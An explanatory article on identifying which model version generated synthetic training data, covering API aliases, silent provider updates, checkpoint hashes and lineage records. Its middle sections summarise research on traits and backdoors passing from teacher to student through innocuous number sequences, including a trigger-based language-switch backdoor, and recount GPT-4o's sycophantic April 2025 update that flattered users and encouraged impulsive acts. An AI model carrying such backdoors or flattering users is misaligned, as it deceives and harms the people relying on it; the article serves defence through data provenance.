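# Identifying which model version generated synthetic training data: API aliases, silent updates and missing checkpoint hashes

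## What are model names, snapshots and checkpoints, and what does a lineage record say about them?

Synthetic training data is text generated by one language model (the teacher) and used to train another (the student). Many teachers run only on their developer's servers. Whoever makes the dataset (the producer) reaches such a teacher through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The producer knows the teacher mostly by its name, such as "gpt-4o" or "claude-opus-4-7".

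A model's name is enough for most purposes, but not when someone discovers that one version of a teacher model had a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), an unwanted trait or a serious fault that its outputs may pass on. Anyone who trained a student model on the teacher's text will want to know which examples came from that version. The name may not identify those examples, because a provider can point the same name to a different model or change the software around the model.

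### From prompts to a student

Two lines of notation cover the whole procedure. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, write it like this, apart from an index for the language, which drops out here:

$$\mathcal{X}_T = T(\mathcal{D}_{\text{seed}}), \qquad S_T = \text{SFT}(S_{\text{base}}, \mathcal{X}_T)$$

The producer sends a set of seed prompts, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{seed}}$, to the teacher $T$ and stores the prompt-response pairs as a dataset, $\mathcal{X}_T$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model $S_{\text{base}}$ further to produce the stored response to each prompt, which gives the student $S_T$. In one of the three methods that the paper compares, the teacher also writes the prompts. It receives a few example pairs and generates a new one.

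Miranda and her colleagues did this with ten teacher models in six languages, producing more than 1.4 million examples and 240 student models. Each teacher generated about 10,500 pairs per language, and training on more than that improved the students little. Training one student took about an hour and a half on two nodes of a computing cluster. At that pace, even a teacher version that is in service only briefly can affect many students.

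The letter $T$ stands for one fixed model. Nine of the ten teachers had published weights, so the researchers could keep them fixed. The tenth was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the only one for which the paper's table lists no size. For that teacher, the assumption that $T$ stayed the same from the first prompt to the last depends on OpenAI not having changed the model.

### What happens to one request

A language model computes with its weights, usually billions of numbers adjusted during training. A checkpoint is one exact set of saved weights. API customers of a closed model receive a name that leads to a checkpoint, but never the checkpoint itself. A snapshot is a model version whose name the provider intends to keep fixed to that version. An alias is a name that the provider may re-point, which means moving it to a newer snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of recurring faults in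 programs that call language models, gives an example from OpenAI, in which "gpt-4o" is an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is a snapshot.

Suppose a producer wants a model to explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old. In the format described in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the request contains a model string, the input, optional instructions that OpenAI inserts into the model's context, and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The producer wrote all of this and can log it.

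The provider's software must then resolve the model string to something that runs. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, is unusually open about this step. Its software recognises a string such as "~anthropic/claude-opus-latest" as an alias, selects the newest visible model in that family, forwards the request, and includes the selected model's name in the response. The alias resolves to Claude Opus 4.8 while that is the newest model, and to a different model after the next release, without any change to the producer's code.

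Readers can't reliably tell from a model name's format whether it is an alias. *MC-CXR* (2026), a benchmark of chest X-rays for models that read images, lists "claude-opus-4-7" as an alias in its careful table of the closed models queried in May 2026, but according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, it is a snapshot. Anthropic has left the date out of its snapshot names since the Claude 4.6 generation, and dateless names are aliases only for earlier models (such as "claude-sonnet-4-5"). The mistake in *MC-CXR* makes the record look less exact than it is, which is safer than mistaking an alias for a snapshot and making the record look more exact than it is.

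Next a router sends the request to a server, a step the producer can't see. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts that serve other developers' models, and found that none disclosed in its API responses which route a request had taken. A router can also send a single request to a different model from the one the producer asked for, which is called a fallback.

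On the server, the weights turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), sampling code picks a token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The serving stack is everything around the weights that shapes this answer: routers, system prompts, safety classifiers, sampling code, numerical precision and hardware. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights behind a model ID constant, but warns in the same document that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as the whole hidden procedure between input and output, which may contain more than one language model. They argue that an outsider cannot reliably attribute a closed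 system's behaviour to the language model inside it. Likewise, a fault in a synthetic dataset may come from the checkpoint or the stack, and a reader cannot tell which from the text. A silent update is a change the provider makes to either one that affects outputs and is not announced.

OpenAI returns metadata with the answer: an identifier for the response, the time of creation, a model name, token counts and, if the producer set a service tier, the tier that handled the request, which can differ from the one the producer chose. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* similarly includes a model version, a time and a response identifier. These fields are all the producer can see of how the provider handled the request. In OpenAI's documented example, the model name is "gpt-6.2-astra" in both the request and the response, and no field holds anything computed from the weights. Abraham and Bucknall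 describe the returned model name as "provider-asserted". Even when the name includes a date, they found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it were the ones the provider had evaluated under that name.

### Weights on one's own disk

Michaelov and colleagues count a model as open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A producer who downloads such a model to use as the teacher has its files and can hash them. A hash, or digest, is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing any bit of the file changes the string. If two people's files have the same hash, the files are, for all practical purposes, identical, even if each person calls the model by a different name.

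*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes that read a model's internal activations, contains such a record. It identifies each full-size model by a revision hash and by its repository on Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish weights. For example, it lists "mistralai/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" at revision c170c708c41d. Anybody can use these two identifiers to fetch that exact revision.

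The same study also used a four-bit copy of one model, whose weights had been rounded to save memory. The study had hashes for the copy's files but could not confirm that the copy came from the same revision as the full-precision model it used, so it could not attribute the differences between the two to rounding. A hash identifies a file but does not show where the file came from. If the full-precision revision turned out to be compromised, the hash of the four-bit file would not show whether it had inherited the fault.

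Published weights can also change or disappear. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and to keep a copy if they can. The serving stack still matters, but the data producer now controls it and can record the software version, precision and hardware.

None of this helps a producer who uses an open-weight model through a hosting service, because the producer still has only a name for the model that generated the data, even though the weights are public. Among the services that Abraham and Bucknall examined, the only exception is Replicate, which identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents.

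### What a record contains and what it leaves open

A lineage record is the metadata stating which model, settings and inputs produced a dataset or a single example. It can be as short as "generated with model X, autumn 2026", and real ones are sometimes not much longer. *STILTS-NLI* (2026) trained a model to turn plain-language requests into commands for STILTS, a toolkit astronomers use to work with data tables. The paper names the teachers behind its few thousand training pairs only as Claude 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with further batches of about 100 from NotebookLM. "Claude 3.5" is a generation with several models in it, and NotebookLM is a Google application, so neither name identifies a specific model.

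A reader of "model X, autumn 2026" who has just learned that one version of X was compromised would have to ask:

- Is X a snapshot or an alias? Google alone uses four patterns of name (stable, preview, latest and experimental).
- If it is an alias, where did it lead, and when? OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows the name "chat-latest" moving on October 7 and again on November 24, so "chat-latest, autumn 2026" covers three different snapshots.
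- Can anybody still find out? In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer wanted to know when "gpt-4o" had begun to lead to the snapshot of August 6, 2024. A reply offered a list of aliases and the snapshots they stood for, which does not answer a question about when.
- Did the producer copy the name from the request or from the response? With an alias these can differ.
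- Whose servers answered: the developer's own, a cloud host's, or those of whichever provider a router picked that minute?
- Did a fallback model write some of the answers?
- What system prompt and settings did the producer use?
- If there were several teachers, which examples are X's?

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences. More than a fifth had what they call model ambiguity, meaning that a reader cannot determine the exact model behind a result. They ask researchers to give an endpoint version, a commit ID (the identifier of one saved state of a repository) or an access date. A date is the weakest of these, because it identifies the model only if somebody knows which version the name pointed to on that day. Michaelov and colleagues say that an approximate version and a date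 can at least show when one should *not* assume the same behaviour.

Software can record much more than a line in a paper. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library of the same name that attaches to every example a chain of entries that later steps can extend but not alter. Each entry contains the name of the processing step, a version string, the time in UTC, a hash of the configuration and free-form notes, where the software puts the teacher's model identifier and token counts. At the end of a run, the library also records a SHA-256 hash (SHA-256 is a standard hash function) of every output file. It identifies the teacher only by a model string, which in the library's own examples is the alias "openai/gpt-4o-mini". A producer can therefore use this record to prove that the dataset has not changed since the run, but not to identify the weights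 that generated it.

### Naming, reproducing, tracing

How good a record has to be depends on its purpose. One purpose is only to tell readers roughly which model was used. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) proposes that publishers add a structured field for model version and query date, which would serve this purpose well.

According to the same paper, reproducing an output requires the temperature, the prompt and the output format as well as identical weights. Even when all of these match, the output may differ. Microsoft lets users of its hosted OpenAI models fix a seed, the number that starts the random sampling, but promises only a best effort at repeatable answers. It tells them to monitor the "system_fingerprint" field in the response for changes in the backend. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature. Once a provider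 retires a closed model, nobody outside the provider can rerun it.

Tracing means finding all the data that came from one faulty model version. It doesn't require running the teacher again, so it can work years after the teacher is retired, provided the producer recorded the exact version at the time. It is stricter than reproduction in one respect, because it has to account for every example rather than just one. The label on each example must distinguish the faulty version from the versions before and after it. If faulty and sound versions share a label, whoever holds the data must either discard good examples along with the bad or keep some bad ones.

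OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026, and on September 25 fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded the model's understanding of images. The name "gpt-6-sol" didn't change. A producer who had captioned pictures with the model that week and stored the time of each request could find the captions made before the fix and redo them. If the only record were the label "gpt-6-sol, autumn 2026" on the whole dataset, the producer would have to redo every caption or guess which ones came before the fix.

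## Why does it matter exactly which version of a teacher wrote the data?

A reader can find the bad captions from the week of the image bug by comparing each caption with its picture, even without knowing when the producer sent the request. Many other faults are also visible in the data. The teacher writes something wrong and the student learns to repeat it, but a careful reader of the dataset could have caught it. If every fault were like that, a good filter could mostly replace a lineage record.

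Some traits, however, pass from teacher to student through text in which a reader can find no trace of them.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. They gave a teacher a trait, through fine-tuning or a system prompt, and had it generate number sequences, code or written-out reasoning unrelated to that trait. They then removed everything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest, but the student still acquired the trait. The traits included harmless preferences for an animal and forms of misalignment, meaning a general tendency towards harmful behaviour.

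The main experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1, which is no longer available. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, therefore reran the number experiment on models they could download. One of their teachers was Qwen2.5-7B with a system prompt telling it that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time. They repeatedly gave it a short run of integers and asked for up to ten more between 0 and 999, until they had 30,000 completions. They then removed any that were not purely numeric and properly formatted, and used 10,000 of the rest as the training set.

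The student was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, without the system prompt. A control student had the same training, but on numbers from a Qwen model with no system prompt, so that a difference between the two students could be attributed to the teacher's trait.

The effect appeared again, but its size and direction varied. When the trait was a fondness for Donald Trump, the control student named him in about 0.06% of its answers and the other student in about 78%. But students trained on numbers from a Qwen model that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control did. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none.

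The same researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's number sequences from the control's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a reader probably wouldn't have noticed a difference.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a signal in number frequencies, at least in small models. They recorded how often a biased teacher opened its sequences with each number, then took an unbiased model's sequences and replaced every number with a random draw at those frequencies. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, the altered sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo-1B, from a different model family, they produced only 5% to 36%. In similar earlier tests on larger chat models, the effect mostly disappeared when the numbers were shuffled.

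These results may not conflict. A classifier that judges one sequence at a time can easily miss a slight shift in frequencies spread over 10,000 sequences. Comparing whole datasets might reveal the shift, but that requires clean data from the same teacher, and so a record of which teacher it was.

### The shared base model

Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation. They proved that, under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher and trains on the teacher's outputs moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's, whatever those outputs are about. A simplified version with squared error shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights of both models. The teacher takes one small training step, of size $\varepsilon$, that lowers some loss $L$, for instance a loss that is low when the model names owls as its favourite animal:

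$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta, \qquad \Delta = -\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

The student, still at $\theta_0$, now takes a step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's output on some prompt $x$. Let $J_x$ be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. The two models' outputs differ by about $\varepsilon J_x\Delta$, which makes the student's step

$$\delta \approx \eta\varepsilon\, J_x^\top J_x\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\cdot\delta \approx \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

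A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, and to a first approximation the owl loss falls or stays the same. The prompt enters only through $J_x$, so this holds whether the prompt is a question about birds or a list of integers.

If the two models start from different weights, most of the gap between their outputs is unrelated to owls, and the product need not be positive. The argument also covers only one tiny step on complete outputs, while real students take many steps on sampled text. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the change but not its size.

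*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the first experiments, the owl preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. These results suggested that a shared base is necessary, but did not prove it.

It isn't. Tang and colleagues trained students on number sequences from teachers that differed from them in starting weights, in the order of the pretraining data, in size or in architecture. They compared each group with control students that had learned from unbiased numbers, and found some transfer in every pairing:

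| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

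The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. A shared base model makes a very large difference in this setting, but gains can occur without one. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability, so they are a poor guide to ordinary practice.

Two other findings suggest that preferences can also pass between different models. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences crossed between model families through filtered prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers can. In their own experiments, a shared base gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from finished text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. That method needs far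 more access to the teacher than an API customer usually has.

Researchers still disagree about why the base model matters so much for number sequences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a direction in the model's internal activations that induces the trait when added artificially. Such directions fitted text from the model they came from better than text from another model, which would explain the weaker transfer across models. Adding a direction could not induce preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and those preferences did not transfer either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) instead attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M while training all the weights, so LoRA can't fully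 explain the effect.

Versions from a single training run also differ. Tang and colleagues made teachers from successive checkpoints of the same Pythia model. Teachers from early checkpoints showed the preference almost perfectly but passed on little of it, and transfer rose sharply late in the run. Teachers from step 85,000 influenced students from later checkpoints more than students from the same checkpoint. A behavioural test can therefore show that a teacher has a trait without showing how much of it the data will transmit.

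Where a check of the content can miss the trait, the only remaining evidence is the data's origin. The record should therefore state the teacher's base model as well as its exact version, because students with the same base model should be examined first. If the teacher is closed, the producer may be unable to find out its base model.

Even published models can come with incorrect records of their origins. Tang and colleagues had planned to use a set of Pythia variants released as having different random starting weights, but they discovered that the starting weights were the same and had to train replacements.

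### Backdoors

Asking a teacher model about a preference reveals it, but a backdoor shows up only when triggered, so the teacher's everyday answers and a dataset made from them may contain nothing unusual. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists insiders, a bad update and a compromised supply chain as ways a backdoor could get into a model behind an API. It cites the unauthorised or mistaken changes to the system prompt of xAI's Grok in 2025 as a sign that the worry is practical.

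*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that backdoors made with existing methods do not reliably survive distillation, the training of a student on a teacher's outputs. This is probably because someone who generates data without knowing the trigger will seldom put it in a prompt. An attacker who designs the backdoor to survive distillation can do much better, with success rates of up to about 60% on the student.

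Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. They then trained a student only on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names. The rate was nearly as high (20.2%) for female names that were not in the teacher's training data.

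This student learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, information that most students of a closed teacher would lack. The researchers also transferred a backdoor using only sampled numbers from a teacher they had steered internally, but this took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. Plain API text therefore does pose a risk, but on this evidence, transferring a backdoor through numbers takes a lot of data.

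In another of their experiments, a teacher trained to count letters wrote 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. The same effect could make a benchmark score misleading. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) sets up that case with a teacher already trained on benchmark data and a student that sees only the teacher's off-task outputs.

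### When the exact version matters little

Still, not every change is worth tracking. Providers swap hardware, update their inference software and patch models against new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). In May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company adjusted GPT-4o's instructions in ChatGPT so that the model would call the image tool when users wanted a picture. That seems unlikely to harm a student model trained on text. A label that changed with every such adjustment would divide a dataset for no good reason.

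The exact version also doesn't matter if every snapshot inherited the same flaw from the base model. A reader then only needs to know that some version of X wrote the data. If the flaw is visible, as with broken captions or answers that stop halfway, one can delete the bad examples without knowing which model wrote them.

The laboratory results also overstate the danger. The experimenters deliberately gave their teachers a strong trait and had one teacher write all of the student's fine-tuning data. Many real students have a different base model from their teacher and learn from several sources at once. For these students, the hidden transfer of traits through data such as number sequences is probably weak.

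I would still expect exact records to pay for themselves, if only because of timing.

A data producer records the teacher's version before anyone knows which change was harmful. Readers can later merge two version labels if the difference is trivial, but they can't split one label that covers both versions. Deleting visible faults from the data works only when someone knows what to look for, which OpenAI did not in April 2025.

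### GPT-4o, April 24 to 29, 2025

That month OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before the launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

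According to the same account, the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on Monday, April 28, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" had referred to the old version, the faulty version, and the faulty version with a new system prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, some users had one version while others had another.

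It is harder to establish whether the faulty version reached developers. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced an API alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", to point to the latest GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT on March 27, 2025, it confirmed in its release notes that the alias now pointed to the updated model. On April 26, while the faulty version was live, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model.

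OpenAI never confirmed that the API alias served the April update. Neither its release note of April 25 nor its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions the API. The API changelog has no entry for the April move, but it has none for the March move either, an omission that the developer Willison (2025) complained about at the time. The alias very probably served the faulty version, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell at what hour that began or ended, or whether Sunday's change to the system prompt applied to the API.

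As with the image bug, a producer who used the alias and stored request times could exclude data from the affected days. The label "GPT-4o, April 2025" would not be enough, because it could also refer to a dated snapshot such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which the update should not have changed. The producer could not have pinned the version in advance, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* lists no snapshot for the alias except the alias itself. OpenAI had planned a dated release of the March improvements, but according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) it never offered a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o, and it removed the alias on February 17, 2026.

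Searching the data for flattery would help, now that people know to look for it. It might not be enough if the student shares GPT-4o's base model, because Dubiński and colleagues list sycophancy among the traits that have passed between models subliminally, meaning through data that doesn't visibly express them. If the student has an unrelated base, the flattering answers themselves are more likely to be the problem.

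Six weeks later, OpenAI withdrew another version, a snapshot of its small reasoning model o4-mini, after automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. In its June 6 release note, OpenAI said it had deployed the snapshot "less than a week ago" but did not name it or give the exact date.

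## When does the same model name lead to a different model?

OpenAI had said that it would change the model behind "chatgpt-4o-latest", so a careful producer could have avoided that name. Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have both pointed names that contain a date or a version number to newer models, although such names look safer. They usually published a notice on or before the day of the change, which a producer can compare with stored request times.

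### What the providers promise

The name "chat-latest" points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI warns in its changelog that it will update the snapshot regularly. The changelog lists new snapshots on six dates in 2026: May 5, May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24. Consecutive updates were 23 to 62 days apart.

OpenAI also changed what "chat-latest" refers to. Until the summer, it led to the newest model in ChatGPT's "Instant" line. From August 6 it led to the newest model for Plus and Pro subscribers, and from October 7 the description also included business customers. Outputs from June and August would therefore come from models that OpenAI had picked by different rules. None of the six entries identifies the snapshot it announces, so a producer who logs the date of a request still can't look up the exact version.

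A version number in front of "latest" helps little. OpenAI introduced "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" on March 3, 2026, and moved it 13 days later.

OpenAI made changes to some other model names much easier to trace. On January 13, 2026, it moved five names to snapshots from December 2025. One was "gpt-4o-mini-transcribe", which turns speech into text. In the changelog, OpenAI listed the dated names of both the new snapshot and the old one (March 20, 2025), and said that anyone who still needed the old one could call it by its dated name. A producer who had made transcripts that month could split them at January 13. Only transcripts from January 13 would remain uncertain, because the changelog doesn't include the hour of the change.

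Google uses four patterns for model names, and only "latest" names are meant to switch to a different model. Google changes the model behind a "latest" name with every new release, which can be a stable, preview or experimental model, and gives two weeks' notice by email. It promises at least two weeks' notice before it deprecates a preview model (marks it for withdrawal), but promises almost nothing for experimental models. A stable name points to one specific model, and stable models "usually don't change".

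An email about an alias change reaches only customers at the time, so people who read a dataset two years later have to rely on the public changelog. There, Google recorded that "gemini-flash-latest" moved to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on January 21, 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. Google then released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between July and September. Under Google's own policy, the alias should have moved each time, but the changelog lists no such move. From the changelog alone, data labelled "gemini-flash-latest, September 2026" could have come from at least two different models.

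Anthropic makes the firmest promise that the weights behind each model ID will stay the same. It also rules out changes to an ID's configuration and gives every updated version its own ID. Besides the aliases for older models, producers still have to watch for different spellings of the same ID. Amazon's cloud adds a prefix and a suffix to the snapshot name "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", and Google's puts an "@" before the date. Two datasets with different labels can therefore come from the same teacher, so a search for a compromised version has to cover all the spellings.

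DeepSeek has mostly kept the same model name and changed the model behind it. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the name "deepseek-chat" moved to a new version eleven times between May 2024 and April 2026, twice within one week in September 2025. Some of the changes were large. When DeepSeek replaced V3 with V3-0324 in March 2025, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 39.6 to 59.4. V3.1-Terminus, released on September 22, 2025, reduced the mixing of Chinese and English and the occasional stray characters that users had reported. Anybody cleaning a dataset from "deepseek-chat" would want to know whether each example was generated before or after that date.

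From August 2025, the API names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" pointed to the same model, the first without written-out reasoning and the second with it. If a version of that model turned out to be compromised, data generated under either name would be suspect.

### The Gemini preview of March 2025

Google released "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" on April 4, 2025. The "03-25" refers to March 25, when Google released an experimental version named "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25". On May 6, Google released a newer preview, 05-06, and began redirecting requests for the March preview to the new one.

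Google's blog post about the new model, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, announced the redirect in a single sentence and told developers that they didn't need to do anything. The sentence was easy to miss, and Willison (2025) found it at the end of the post only after he had rushed out a release of his own software to support the name ending in 05-06.

Developers who missed it saw only that their results had changed. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one of them described requesting 03-25 and getting answers that broke off early. The response listed the model version as 05-06. The developer took this for an error and spent hours looking for a fault in the code, assuming that a wrong model name would normally produce an error message.

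For a few days, the March model remained available in two other places. Users in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* reported that the experimental name led to it until Google paused free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand. They also found it on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, under the same name that Google was redirecting on the Gemini API.

They no longer trusted the returned name, so they tested this by sending the same requests to different names on Vertex AI, with a fixed random seed and the temperature set to zero. They then compared the text, the token counts and the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens). They reported that the March and May previews there gave completely different results, while the March preview and the experimental version gave identical ones. This is a forum post without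 published data, but the method is sound because two different models would be very unlikely to agree on all three measures.

On the same day in May 2025, one model name led to two different models, depending on which Google service a producer called. A lineage record with the full dated name and the exact time would still have been ambiguous unless it also included the endpoint, the address to which the producer sent the request.

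It is less clear whether the May model was worse. People in the thread complained that it handled long documents less well, and one cited a public benchmark in which the March model had answered 90% of questions correctly at a length of 120,000 tokens. After the redirect, the two preview names had nearly the same benchmark results, and only the experimental name still matched the old performance. People who are happy with an update seldom join a thread like that, so the complaints are weak evidence of the average user's experience. The benchmark is stronger evidence, because its score for "03-25" had become a score for a different model.

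According to the thread's title, Google formally responded after eight days. In June, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini models, gave a fuller explanation in a live audio session that simonw (2025) transcribed. Doshi said that Google released previews to learn from developers, who found bugs that its own tests had missed, and that this feedback had improved the models' use of tools from one preview to the next. Doshi added that the team was now trying not to "just hot swap the model" and to give enough notice.

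Google gave more notice the next time. On June 5 it announced that it would redirect the May preview to the finished model, "gemini-2.5-pro", on June 26, and that day it redirected the March name too. In under twelve weeks, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" had pointed to three models. The change still surprised some users. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer noticed that the answers had become less detailed and less correct and now resembled those of the finished model. A reply confirmed the redirect and linked to the changelog.

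### Stable names

In March 2026 Google again moved a preview name, "gemini-3-pro-preview", this time to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eleven days earlier, it had announced that it would shut down the older model. A producer who read that would expect requests to fail, but they succeeded and returned output from the newer model. "gemini-pro-latest" had pointed to "gemini-3-pro-preview" since January, so for a while one moving name may have led to another.

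On October 8, 2026, however, Google also redirected two stable names. Requests for "gemini-3.5-flash", which Google had used as an example when explaining stable names, now go to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the deprecations and the redirects in the same changelog entry, with no earlier warning there. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been out for eight weeks, and its introductory price was supposed to last until the end of the year.

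Strictly speaking, Google's statement that stable models usually don't change is consistent with what happened. The statement is about the models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not change. Google stopped serving it under that name. The distinction makes no practical difference to a lineage record, because the data is labeled with the name.

The replacement also behaves differently. Google built Gemini 3.6 Flash partly in response to developers who found 3.5 too wordy. If a producer started a dataset in September and finished it in November, requesting "gemini-3.5-flash" throughout, the answers would probably be longer in the first part than in the second. If someone later found a backdoor in Gemini 3.6 Flash, a search for that name would miss the second part unless the producer had also saved the model version from the responses.

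### DeepSeek's version numbers

DeepSeek introduced "deepseek-v4-flash" and "deepseek-v4-pro" in April 2026. The version number made these names look more specific than "deepseek-chat", and for the first few months they were. But on July 31, DeepSeek replaced the preview behind "deepseek-v4-flash" with the final release, and on August 13 it did the same for "deepseek-v4-pro". Both times it told developers they could keep using the same name to get the latest version.

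On September 10 DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed the name "deepseek-v4-flash" to its successor, V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek had already changed the model behind that name in July, but it had redone only the post-training, the later stage in which a developer turns a general text predictor into an assistant, and had kept the architecture and size. DeepSeek (2026) described V4.1 Flash at its release as having a new architecture and new pretraining methods. A student built on the V4 Flash base therefore shares a base with the teachers used under that name in May and August, but not with the one used in late September. Hidden traits pass much more easily between models with the same base, so someone checking that student for them would start with the data from before September 10.

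The newer name, "deepseek-flash", has no full version number, and DeepSeek already upgraded the model behind it on October 17. After the upgrade, the model's score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines, rose from 36.8 to 42.6.

DeepSeek also planned to send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash until a V4.1 Pro was ready. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported the reason DeepSeek gave API users, which was that the smaller model had done better on performance, cost and speed in internal and external tests. According to IT Home's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), DeepSeek announced the plan on September 9, postponed it on September 10 to noon Beijing time on September 14, and dropped it on September 11. It kept V4 Pro in service at the same price, "in response to user demand", as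 its changelog puts it.

DeepSeek corrected the changelog but not the release announcement, which still says that all "deepseek-v4-pro" requests will go to V4.1 Flash from September 14. A reader who finds only the announcement would wrongly attribute data that V4 Pro generated in late September to V4.1 Flash. Notices of future changes are weak evidence of which model a name led to. A log of what actually happened is better evidence, and so is an invoice in this case, because DeepSeek had planned to bill redirected requests at the Flash rate, which was 4 yuan per million output tokens outside peak hours, compared with 13.5 yuan for V4 Pro.

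Older DeepSeek versions, unlike Google's, can be downloaded. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, noted that the weights of April's V4 Pro and July's V4 Flash are available to anyone. The API name no longer points to either version, but an investigator who suspects one of them can still run it.

### Hosts and resellers

A hosting service can also redirect the name of an open-weight model. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The original 7-billion-parameter model is still on Hugging Face, which makes the error hard to notice later. An investigator who saw the name on a dataset generated this way would examine the original and perhaps find nothing wrong with it, because the other model had written the data.

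An intermediary can also identify model versions more precisely than the developer does. In August 2026, OpenRouter listed the final version of V4 Pro with a date, as "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813". DeepSeek's own API used the name "deepseek-v4-pro" both before and after the update. Willison linked to OpenRouter's page because DeepSeek had no obvious announcement yet.

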